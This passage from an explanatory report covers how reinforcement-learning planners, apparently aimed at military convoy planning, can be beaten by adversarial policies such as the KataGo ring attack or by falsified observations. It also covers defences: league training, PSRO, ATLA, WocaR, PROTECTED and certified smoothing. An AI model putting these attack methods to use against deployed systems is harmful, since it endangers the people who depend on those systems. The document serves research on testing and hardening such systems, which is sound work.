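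Whether the same could happen in mission planning depends on what the designers can vary in training. The robot's designers could train it over a wide range of finger friction that probably included the true value, so they did not need to know that value exactly. It is much harder to define a range that includes an enemy's next tactic. An enemy who has watched a few convoys can also change its behaviour in response, whereas friction stays the same however the hand moves.

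## Can an opponent win simply by behaving unexpectedly?

An enemy that cannot reach the planner's data, training or orders can still choose how it behaves, and experiments with games show that this can be enough to win. An adversarial policy is a way of acting, found by search or training, that makes one particular opponent fail. It obeys the rules of the game and may be useless against anyone else. In the best-documented case, a Go program far stronger than any human lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

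### Robots that fell over by themselves

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had trained against past versions of each other. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normally trained blocker stopped the runner 47 per cent of the time. The adversarial blocker trained for much less time but stopped the runner 86 per cent of the time. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

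To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99 per cent of the time, so seeing the blocker must have caused the falls. But hiding the blocker was a poor remedy, because normal blockers then stopped the runner 78 per cent of the time.

The attack did not always work. In sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it, but two others lost less often to it than to ordinary opponents. The attack was also much weaker between four-legged robots, where each robot observes fewer numbers describing its opponent's joint positions. If that pattern holds more widely, tracking hundreds of enemy vehicles could make a planner more vulnerable,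 because the enemy would control more of what it observes.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's success rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

### A Go program and a ring of stones

These robots were clumsy, so a more capable program might have resisted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search of possible continuations. The attacker could feed any position into the network and see the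 output, but could not read the network's internal numbers. The attacker learned only from games against copies of KataGo that were no longer learning.

The first attacker exploited the way games end by tricking KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

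The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and produced a better attacker. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unrepaired KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attack used a lot of computing, about 14 per cent as much as KataGo's training, or roughly six years on one graphics processor.

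KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of a typical game that it lost, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A commander who relied on a planning system's confidence estimates could be misled in the same way.

A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones, which is normally an overwhelming advantage. Other people have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way. The trained attacker won only 6.1 per cent of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The human could adapt the idea to a new opponent, but the attacking program still predicted replies as if it were playing KataGo. An enemy might similarly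 find a trick that works on a planner it can obtain, then have its officers try the trick on a planner it cannot obtain. Nobody has published a test of this with mission planners.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Go should be easy to defend because a player has a limited number of legal moves, the program plays far better than people, and people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and trained new attackers against each.

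KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, which was to start a small share of training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker stopped winning, but after further training that used 8 per cent as much computing as the defence, it won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on the same strategy. Another attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions prohibited the capture.

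For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each new defender usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But new attackers could still beat the final defender.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might cause errors in judging large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional strength but had the same weakness.

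| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice positions | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
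| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The outside attacker that beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games won only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 steps per move. But the defenders seem to have learned particular rings instead of the general idea. KataGo's developer, commenting on the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that there are combinatorially many ring situations, so examples can cover only a small part of them.

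Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against itself. An opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning has the same blind spots. The ring attacker also plays so badly otherwise that self-play would probably have eliminated its style long before it produced the ring.

### Exploitability in a two-road game

Exploitability measures how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed policy than against optimal play. For example, suppose the convoy has no sensor and the enemy has one ambush party, which it must place on one of the two roads. An ambush on either road takes 30 points off the convoy's score, which the table shows. The enemy gains whatever the convoy loses, so the game is zero-sum.

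| | Ambush on the short road | Ambush on the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes the short road | −20 | 10 |
| Convoy takes the long road | 4 | −26 |

If the convoy takes the short road with probability p, it earns on average

−20p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 24p

when the enemy waits on the short road, and

10p − 26(1 − p) = 36p − 26

when the enemy waits on the long road. As p rises, the first score falls and the second rises, so the convoy's worst case is least bad where the two are equal. This happens at p = 0.5. By tossing a coin, the convoy earns −8 wherever the enemy waits. The enemy can hold the convoy to −8 by waiting on the short road 60 per cent of the time. Neither side can do better against a sensible opponent, so −8 is the value of the game. The exploitability of a convoy policy π is

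exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of U(π, σ)

where v is the value of the game and U(π, σ) is the convoy's average score when the enemy follows policy σ. A convoy that always takes the short road scores −20 once the enemy notices, so its exploitability is −8 − (−20) = 12. For a convoy that always takes the long road it is 18. A convoy that takes the short road 60 per cent of the time scores −10.4 at worst, so its exploitability is 2.4, and for the coin toss it is zero.

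A good average score can hide high exploitability. Against an enemy that waits on the short road only one time in ten, always taking the short road earns 7, while choosing a road by coin toss still earns −8. Anyone who tested both policies only against that enemy would choose always taking the short road, which a smarter enemy could exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about programs that reached human-level win rates at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft before people or other programs found consistent counter-strategies.

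Nobody can calculate the exact exploitability of a policy in a game as large as Go. A trained attacker's win rate gives a lower bound, because the best possible opponent must do at least as well. The bound for KataGo is very high, whereas a perfect player that took black and white equally often would lose at most half of its games to any opponent. A failed attack gives much less information, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

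### Training against more than one opponent

In plain self-play, the program plays against its current self, learns from the result, and repeats. It loses games when it makes mistakes that its current version can exploit, so those mistakes tend to disappear. But learning can also cycle. If the convoy always takes the short road, the enemy learns to wait there. The convoy then switches to the long road, the enemy follows, and the convoy switches back. Both sides keep learning, but at each stage the convoy's exploitability is 12 or 18.

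Fictitious play avoids this by training each side against the average of the opponent's past behaviour. In the two-road game, the averages approach the coin toss for the convoy and the 60–40 split for the enemy. In a large game, each side can learn only an approximate response to an approximate average, so its strategy still has gaps.

League training keeps a pool of opponents. DeepMind used it to train AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. As *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the method, a main agent trains continuously, mostly against the opponents in the pool that it has trouble beating. An exploiter trains only against the newest main agent, to find a way to beat it, and starts from scratch in each generation. AlphaStar also had exploiters that looked for weaknesses in the whole pool.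 If the convoy were the main agent and took the short road 60 per cent of the time, an exploiter would learn to wait there and gain 2.4 points. A copy of the exploiter would then join the pool, and the convoy would learn to take the long road more often.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, build the pool more systematically:

1. Each side starts with one policy. Suppose the convoy always takes the short road and the enemy always waits on the long one.
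2. Each side trains a best response to the other's current mixture. The enemy learns to wait on the short road and adds that policy to its pool. The convoy is already doing the best it can against an enemy on the long road.
3. The program plays all the policies against each other and calculates the best mixture for each side. The convoy still has only one policy, so the enemy always waits on the short road, and the convoy scores −20.
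4. The convoy trains a response to that, learns to take the long road, and adds the policy to its pool.
5. The score table is now complete. Its solution is the coin toss and the 60–40 split, neither side can find a better response, and training stops.

PSRO finished quickly here because the convoy had only two fixed policies. A planner that chooses between two roads for each of 100 possible sensor readings has 2¹⁰⁰ fixed policies, more than 10³⁰. PSRO need not find them all, but each addition takes a full training run, which can miss the best response. Leagues have the same problem. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) notes that exploiters become a bottleneck because they take longer to find counter-strategies as the main agent improves. In the nine-round Go defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

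In two studies, training against a range of opponents generally made agents harder to exploit, but did not make them impossible to exploit. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied groups of six agents in which one might try to take more than its share. League training lowered the exploitability score to between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for training against one fixed opponent and 6 for an unprotected group. *FightLadder* (2024) tested agents on the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents trained with leagues or PSRO were mostly harder to exploit than one trained only against the game's built-in opponents, but a new opponent trained against a frozen PSRO agent still beat it 97 per cent of the time when it played on the left and 88 per cent on the right.

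Plain self-play can also reduce exploitability. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), the longer a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker trained through self-play, the harder it was for new opponents to exploit. Each opponent had only a million steps of training, so one trained for longer might have done better.

### A superhuman player under fog of war

Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, military planners never have complete information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a game that also hides information. Each player commands armies on a grid, sees only the cells they own and those next to them, and tries to capture the opponent's general. Players can feint on one flank and attack on the other, or send an army through territory the opponent can't see to strike from behind.

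The agent trained with PPO for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current self and receiving a reward only for winning or losing. For the version they released onto the public ladder, Straka and colleagues averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They expected this to preserve the agent's responses to opponents it no longer met in self-play, which is similar to the aim of fictitious play. Over two months, the released agent won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

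This is good evidence that an agent can become very strong under hidden information without a league. Straka and colleagues also cite a large study in which carefully tuned simple methods matched or beat PSRO on standard games of this kind. But strength against people is a weak test of exploitability, because people can overlook a weakness. The player who lost 189–67 faced the same unchanged network in all 256 games, so there was probably no obvious trick to find. However, KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the ring before their attacker discovered it.

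Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman based on results that include no test against an opponent trained to beat a frozen copy of it. Anyone with a copy could run such a test with fairly little computing time, because the team's public simulator can play more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor.

### Choosing a stronger enemy plan

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026), from the private company Anote AI, presents COA-Bench, which applies the idea of a responding opponent directly to courses of action. It contains 50 synthetic scenarios based on five templates, such as intercepting ships or suppressing air defences. In each, Blue has a fixed plan and a program generates Red's plan at random. Blue won 92 per cent of the scenarios when Red used a single generated plan, and 82 per cent when Red generated eight plans and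 used the one with the highest quality score.

The difference is five scenarios out of 50. Vidra and colleagues call Red's choice a sampled best response, but the quality score combines only the effectiveness, cost and risk of Red's own plan. Given the same eight plans, Red would therefore choose the same one whatever Blue was doing. In the two-road game, this would be like choosing the better-equipped ambush party without considering which road the convoy takes. A real best response to Blue's plan could do much more damage.

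They also tested a more elaborate Blue planner, in which five programs proposed plans, others criticised them, and a final step revised the best two. It raised Blue's advantage score from 0.485 to 0.509, but Blue still won 82 per cent of the scenarios. A simple attrition formula that depends partly on the same quality score determines the winner of each scenario, so a high win rate does not mean a plan would work in a detailed combat simulation or in the field.

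Vidra and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They warn that plans experts would reject may score well, and that 50 scenarios built from templates cannot represent real planning. During development, they found and fixed a scenario setting that had no effect on the plans. The experiment did not include a learned planner. It supports the modest point that testing a plan against one enemy response can make it look too good, but it cannot reliably show how often a real planner would lose.

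### People against a military AI

A more realistic test may come from the Mindgame Tournament, which the US Marine Corps announced in October 2026. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors can apply to play online against an AI-controlled enemy in Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame. The scenarios include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot developed the AI. The Marine Corps says the AI does not follow a script, and uses game theory to generate courses of action and adapt them to its opponent. Harper does not say whether the AI was trained with reinforcement learning.

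Play was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results were public in the first week of December. The top performers will win prizes, so players have a reason to look for strange tactics that beat the AI. Their chances of finding one will depend partly on how many times they can play the same version. The attackers that beat KataGo could play as many games as their computers allowed, and lost nothing when a trick failed.

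## Which training methods make a planner resist false observations?

A planner trained only on true reports learns to treat every report as true. The obvious remedy is to falsify some reports during training, but early attempts went badly. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) falsified the observations of a simulated one-legged robot during half of its training steps. When tested without any attack, the robot scored 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. They argued that researchers had borrowed the method from image recognition without working out what a good policy under attack would look like.

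Their answer begins with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary kind the set B(s) from the equation for the best attack, which contains the states that the attacker can make the planner see when the true state is s. The world itself still moves on from the true state. The planner's objective is

max over π of min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the planner's policy and ν is the attacker's rule for choosing what the planner sees. This is a minimax objective: the planner looks for the policy whose worst case is best.

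An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best in every state and never needs to act at random, but neither property is guaranteed when an attacker can falsify observations. Suppose a convoy must choose between two bridges using an aerial photograph that shows which one is open, and an attacker can swap the photograph. A convoy that follows the photograph will always reach the closed bridge, and one that always goes left will succeed only when the left bridge is open. Tossing a coin succeeds half the time whichever bridge is open, which no fixed rule can match. But when the left bridge is open, always going left does better than tossing a coin, so the coin toss isn't best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved both points with a three-state example. Designers may therefore have to decide which situations matter most.

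### What robustness costs the convoy

Return to the convoy with the ambush sensor, and assume that the attacker can set every report and knows whether an ambush is waiting. The convoy has some probability of taking the short road after an alarm and some probability of taking it after silence. Call the higher of these M and the lower one m. If an ambush is waiting, the attacker shows the reading that makes the short road more likely, and if the road is clear, it shows the other. The convoy then earns

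0.1 × (4 − 24M) + 0.9 × (4 + 6m) = 4 − 2.4M + 5.4m

on average. This is highest when M and m are both 1, so the best defence is to ignore the sensor and always take the short road.

| Policy | Nobody attacks | Attacker sets every report |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor | 8.62 | 1.6 |
| Always take the short road | 7 | 7 |

The price of robustness is how much a defence loses when nobody attacks. Here, the convoy loses 1.62 by ignoring the sensor when there is no attack and gains 5.4 when there is one. Ignoring the sensor is therefore better on average only if attacks happen on more than 1.62 / (1.62 + 5.4), or about 23 per cent, of missions.

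The result depends on what B(s) contains. If the attacker cannot alter the readings, the convoy should follow them. A designer who assumes too powerful an attacker will therefore get a planner that ignores good information. The model also assumes that the enemy does not move its ambushes in response to the convoy's habit.

### Penalising changes of action

An attacker who can make only small changes to the observation can do little harm if those changes hardly affect what the policy does. Zhang and colleagues proved that the reward lost to the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest shift that an allowed false observation can cause in the policy's action probabilities.

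*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects an error in the constant, which becomes 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. Its version of the bound also uses the average, over the states the policy visits, of how much attacks shift the action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000R. The total discounted rewards of two policies can differ by at most 200R, so the bound is informative only if the average shift is less than one percentage point. The bound explains why the method should help, but it is too loose to guarantee performance over a long mission.

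The method adds a penalty to the training objective:

κ × max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

For each state s in the training data, the program looks for the false state ŝ that would change the policy's action most, then adjusts the network to make that change smaller. The weight κ sets the importance of reducing this change relative to the mission score. One way to do the search is convex relaxation, which calculates a range that always contains the network's outputs for all allowed inputs. In its simplest form, the program passes a range through each layer instead of a single number. For example, an input between 0.4 and 0.6 with a network weight of 2 contributes between 0.8 and 1.2.

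In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most one level of brightness took an ordinary agent from a perfect score of 21 to the worst possible, −21, but an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. The penalty can also help when nobody attacks. A simulated humanoid robot, which is hard to train, scored 6,624 with it and 5,271 without it.

Too heavy a penalty makes a policy unresponsive. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the one-legged robot's score without an attack fell to 1,436 at the highest penalty weight tested. Designers usually find the weight by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead let the designer set a minimum score under attack. The program raises the weight whenever the policy scores below that minimum and lowers it otherwise.

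Training a planner to keep its actions steady when observations are false does not make a dangerous plan safe. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate this with two routes home, one passing right beside a bomb. Both are fine when nobody interferes, but even a slight deviation on the route beside the bomb is fatal. A convoy on a road along the edge of a minefield has the same problem.

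### Training against a learned attacker

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) is meant to expose such plans. The program trains an attacker against a frozen planner, then trains the planner against the frozen attacker, and repeats. The planner learns to avoid the minefield road because the attacker has learned to exploit it.

A planner facing a fixed attacker is in a partially observed Markov decision process, because its observations no longer reliably show the true state. It can therefore benefit from remembering earlier observations. The ATLA paper showed this on a small grid with traps, where the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one square. A policy without memory repeatedly walked into a trap, while a modern solver for partially observed problems found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward. Such solvers work only on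 fairly simple problems, so the paper's robot experiments used a neural network with memory. Memory alone did not protect the robots. A four-legged robot with memory but no training against attacks scored −513 under attack.

Training an attacker is hard when observations are large, because the attacker has to choose a false value for every number in the observation. PA-ATLA, a later version of ATLA, lets the attacker choose a harmful action for the planner, then calculates a false observation that will make the planner take it. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), this makes attacks practical on problems as large as Atari games, which ATLA struggles with.

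Both versions roughly double the experience and computing that training needs. The attacker must also be the right strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that overly aggressive attacks can make the task impossible, leaving the planner nothing to learn from, while weak attacks produce little robustness.

### Estimating the worst case directly

Liang and colleagues avoid training an attacker. Their method, WocaR, learns a second value function that assumes the attacker will interfere at every later step:

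Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

A(s′) is the set of actions that the attacker could trick the policy into taking in the next state s′. The program estimates this set by convex relaxation. The equation calculates value as if the planner will next take the worst action in A(s′), rather than its best action as in Bellman's equation.

Suppose a road leads to a junction where the left turn is worth 8 and the right turn, into a minefield, is worth −50. The junction's worst-case value is 8 if no allowed false observation can make the policy turn right, and −50 if one can. A value of −50 gives the planner a reason to choose another road long before the junction. WocaR trains the policy to achieve both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. It also applies the action-change penalty most heavily where a wrong action would reduce the reward most.

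WocaR can learn this from the missions the planner has already played. On three of four simulated robots, it needed about half the training time of PA-ATLA. In the Atari game BankHeist, under the strongest attack tested, it scored 754, compared with 489 for the action-change penalty alone and 102 for ordinary training. The calculated limits can include actions that no real attack could cause, so the estimate may be too pessimistic. Liang and colleagues considered only small changes to the input, not attacks such as a conspicuous printed patch.

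### Keeping several policies

A planner that always prepares for the worst loses some performance on every mission, even when no one attacks. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROTECTED, a method that keeps several policies and learns which to use. During training, it adds a policy only if that policy beats every mixture of the existing ones against some attacker. In use, it picks a policy at random for each mission, then raises the probability of picking policies that scored well. A convoy planner could keep both rules from the earlier table, follow its sensor in quiet times, and switch to the short road if its scores fell sharply.

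This needs many missions. With K policies and T missions, the planner's average shortfall from the best single policy in its set is at most

2H √(K ln K / T)

where H is the highest possible score for a mission. For five policies and 800 missions, the limit is 20 per cent of the highest score. For 20 missions it is more than the highest score, so it guarantees nothing. In experiments, PROTECTED found the best of its five policies within 800 episodes. A military planner may never fly that many missions against one enemy, and an attacker could also leave the early missions alone and interfere only with an important one.

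Liu and colleagues proved that some problems require a huge set of policies. In one problem with two states, two actions and H steps, any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies does noticeably worse against some attacker than the best possible response to that attacker. For a 20-step mission, 2ᴴ is more than a million. The simulated robot tasks were much easier, and three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods.

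### How the methods compare

Most of these methods have been tested on the same simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table covers Hopper, which has one leg and observes 11 numbers, and Ant, which has four legs and observes 111. After the measurements were put on a common scale, the attacker could change each number by up to 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for Ant. The first attacker in the table is the kind used in ATLA, and the second is the stronger kind used in PA-ATLA.

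| Training method | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, first attacker | Hopper, second attacker | Ant, no attack | Ant, first attacker | Ant, second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 3,167 | 636 | – | 5,687 | −872 | – |
| Action-change penalty | 3,705 | 1,076 | – | 4,292 | 2,511 | – |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
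| WocaR | 3,616 | 2,390 | 2,579 | 5,596 | 3,822 | 3,164 |
| PROTECTED | 3,652 | 2,526 | 2,896 | 5,769 | 4,524 | 4,312 |

The first two rows come from the ATLA paper and the rest from Liu and colleagues. All the defences helped a great deal. Under attack, an undefended Ant ran the wrong way and earned a negative score, while the best defended one kept about three-quarters of its normal score. Without an attack, the penalty method lowered Ant's score by about a quarter, but the later methods lowered scores little or not at all.

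A planner trained against one kind of attacker can still fail against a stronger one. On Ant, ATLA scored 3,765 against the kind of attacker it had trained with, but only 220 against a stronger kind that appeared later. Liang and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem in PA-ATLA, which taught a two-legged robot to hop on one leg, a behavior that may have worked only against a particular attacker. WocaR's robot learned to lower its body, which is a more general way to stay upright.

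PROTECTED has the highest scores, but its Hopper results varied widely between episodes, so its lead over WocaR there is uncertain. On a two-legged robot, it scored 6,319 without an attack, compared with 4,472 for ordinary training. Such a large lead without an attack suggests that some of its success comes from better training in general. It also took about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR.

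*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes Advis, a newer method that estimates the score under attack from recorded missions. It weights each mission by how much more or less likely an attack would have made its actions. If a policy takes the short road half the time and an attack could raise that to 90 per cent, a recorded trip down the short road counts 1.8 times. The weights multiply across decisions, so twenty such decisions would give one mission a weight of more than 127,000, and a few missions would then dominate the estimate. Advis limits this by using short stretches of each mission and gradually raising the assumed strength of the attack. On the simulated robots, it achieved better worst-case scores than the earlier methods tested, without extra missions or networks.

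The same study tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The settings that produced the strongest attacker against one defence were often ineffective against another, so an agent can look robust because nobody tuned an attacker for it. The figures in the table may therefore be too favourable.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examines which part of one defence provides most of its protection. The defence keeps a list of the states that fit everything the agent has observed and chooses the action with the best worst case across that list. It applies this caution both when learning values and when choosing actions. In a small grid task, cautious learning added less than cautious action choice, and training on attacked data with ordinary learning did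 about as well as standard Q-learning. This suggests that most of the protection comes from caution when choosing actions. The extra calculation slows every decision, which matters for a robot that acts many times a second but much less for a planner with an hour to choose a road.

Evidence from anything like a battle is scarce. Researchers tested the robust-training defences listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) almost entirely on MuJoCo robots and Atari games, though one exception used StarCraft battles. Chen and colleagues successfully attacked StarCraft teams that had trained against a variety of attackers, which is a reason not to assume that good results with robots will carry over.

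### Guarantees from added noise

Certified robustness gives a mathematical lower bound on performance under every attack within a stated limit, whereas the scores so far come only from attacks that somebody tried. The usual technique is smoothing, in which the planner adds random noise to each observation before acting on it. The noise blurs the difference between a true observation and a slightly altered one, so a small alteration cannot change the outcome much.

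Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. It limits the total size of the attacker's changes over a whole mission to ε. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for the purpose of the bound, the worst attacker spends all of ε on a single number in the first report. Certification then comes down to comparing a bell curve with the same curve moved sideways by ε. For a mission that either succeeds or fails, the guaranteed chance of success is

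Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where p is the chance of success with noise but no attack, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

Long missions weaken this guarantee. Suppose the planner succeeds 95 per cent of the time with noise of size 1, and an intruder can change every report by 0.1. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows with the square root of the number of reports.

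| Reports in the mission | Total change | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 400 | 2 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6% |

An AGAMOTTO episode can last 5,000 steps, and at that length the guaranteed chance of success under attack would be practically zero. The real chance could be much higher, since the bound allows for an ideal attacker. More noise would improve the bound but make the planner perform worse.

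A larger difficulty is that the limit applies to the size of numerical changes, and a false report may be a large change. On a map image of 256 × 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 is a total change of 2.56, which nobody would notice. Drawing one false tank as a solid square of 10 × 10 pixels on an empty part of the map is a total change of 10. A guarantee that covers changes only up to 2.56 therefore excludes the tank, although the tank is the more realistic attack. To keep a 74 per cent guarantee against the tank, the planner would need noise ten times as large as the full range of brightness, which would make the map unreadable.

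Another method, ReCePS, can instead set a limit on how many input numbers the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change. This is closer to what a commander would want to know, such as whether a plan would still work after any three false reports. But one false tank on a map image counts as 100 changes, so the planner would need to receive its information as a list of units.

Some certificates cover single decisions. CARRL calculates the lowest value each action could have, given the possible error in the observation, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. CROP can calculate how much an observation would have to change before the policy chose a different action. Liang and colleagues object that these certificates can miss later danger, because an action that looks safe now may lead to a state where the next small attack is disastrous.

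Li and colleagues trained policies to be risk-averse, giving up some average reward to make very bad results less likely. This generally raised the certified bound, especially against larger attacks, but too much caution lowered it again. The bound applies only to the environment in which it was calculated, so it is wrong if the simulator has the wrong missile range.

### Defence as a leader–follower game

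A defender usually has to deploy a policy before the attacker chooses an attack. McMahan and colleagues, whose method for computing the best attack appeared earlier, model this as a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game. The defender commits to a policy, anticipating that the attacker will study it and respond as well as it can. McMahan and colleagues argue against preparing for one known attack, because an attacker could lie about its method to lure the defender into a policy that suits the attacker. If the attacker only wants to do as much harm as possible, the game is zero-sum and the best defence is an equilibrium strategy, like the coin toss in the two-road game.

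The convoy's best defence took one line of algebra, but finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The proof starts with any partially observed Markov decision process and adds an attacker whose only option in each state is to show the planner the observation that the process specifies. Finding the best defence against this attacker is the same as solving the original process. Computer scientists already knew that solving such processes is NP-hard, even for policies without memory and even if a nearly optimal answer would do.

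The problem is much easier if the attacker cannot falsify observations. McMahan and colleagues give an efficient method for missions with a fixed number of steps in which the planner always sees the true state, even if the attacker can change the state, the planner's actions or its rewards. The method works backwards from the last step. It works out the attacker's best response to each possible action and keeps the action that leaves the planner best off, then repeats this for the step before, using the values it has just calculated. The planner gains nothing by acting at random, because the attacker sees each action before responding to it.

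That result excludes the attacks this section is about, but its accompanying example suggests a way to avoid them. In the grid of lava squares described earlier, the defended policy took a path between the two unguarded regions and still scored 3 under the strongest attack. It never entered a region where the attacker could act, so falsifying its position there would have made no difference. The policy could avoid those regions without lowering its score only because a safe path happened to be as good as the original one. A convoy planner could similarly look for routes that never require it to rely on a sensor the enemy can reach.

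McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that even an optimal defence may help little if the attacker is too powerful, and they recommend better detection to limit what an attacker can change unnoticed. In the convoy example, following the sensor would be worthwhile again if detection kept false reports to fewer than 23 per cent of missions.

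## How can a planner reason about being deceived?

After worst-case training, the convoy planner ignores its sensor, which protects it from false alarms but also makes it disregard real ones. A planner that reasons about deception tries to use the information the sensor still provides. When an alarm arrives, it compares how likely a real ambush was to cause the alarm with how likely the enemy was to fake it.

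An ordinary sensor error, such as an alarm set off by a stray animal, can happen on any day regardless of the convoy's plans, but a decoy appears when the enemy wants the convoy to go the other way. *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) describes strategic deception as a cycle in which the deceiver sets a goal, decides how the target should react, works out what to show or hide to get that reaction, carries out the plan, and watches the effect. Because the enemy chooses the reaction before the signal, the planner needs more than the sensor's accuracy to judge how far to trust an alarm.

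### Decoys

Without deception, an alarm in the convoy problem means the probability of ambush is 0.5, and the long road is the better choice whenever that probability is above 0.2.

Now suppose the enemy parks a decoy by the road on half the days when it has no ambush there, and that a decoy always triggers the sensor. In 1,000 missions, the sensor still detects 90 real ambushes. Of the 900 clear missions, 450 have a decoy, and 45 of the other 450 produce an ordinary false alarm. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15 per cent, so the convoy should take the short road despite the alarm.

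| Clear missions with a decoy | Chance of ambush after an alarm | Score if the convoy obeys every alarm | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| One in five | 26% | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| One in three | 20% | 7 | 7 |
| Half | 15% | 6.19 | 7 |
| All | 9% | 3.76 | 7 |

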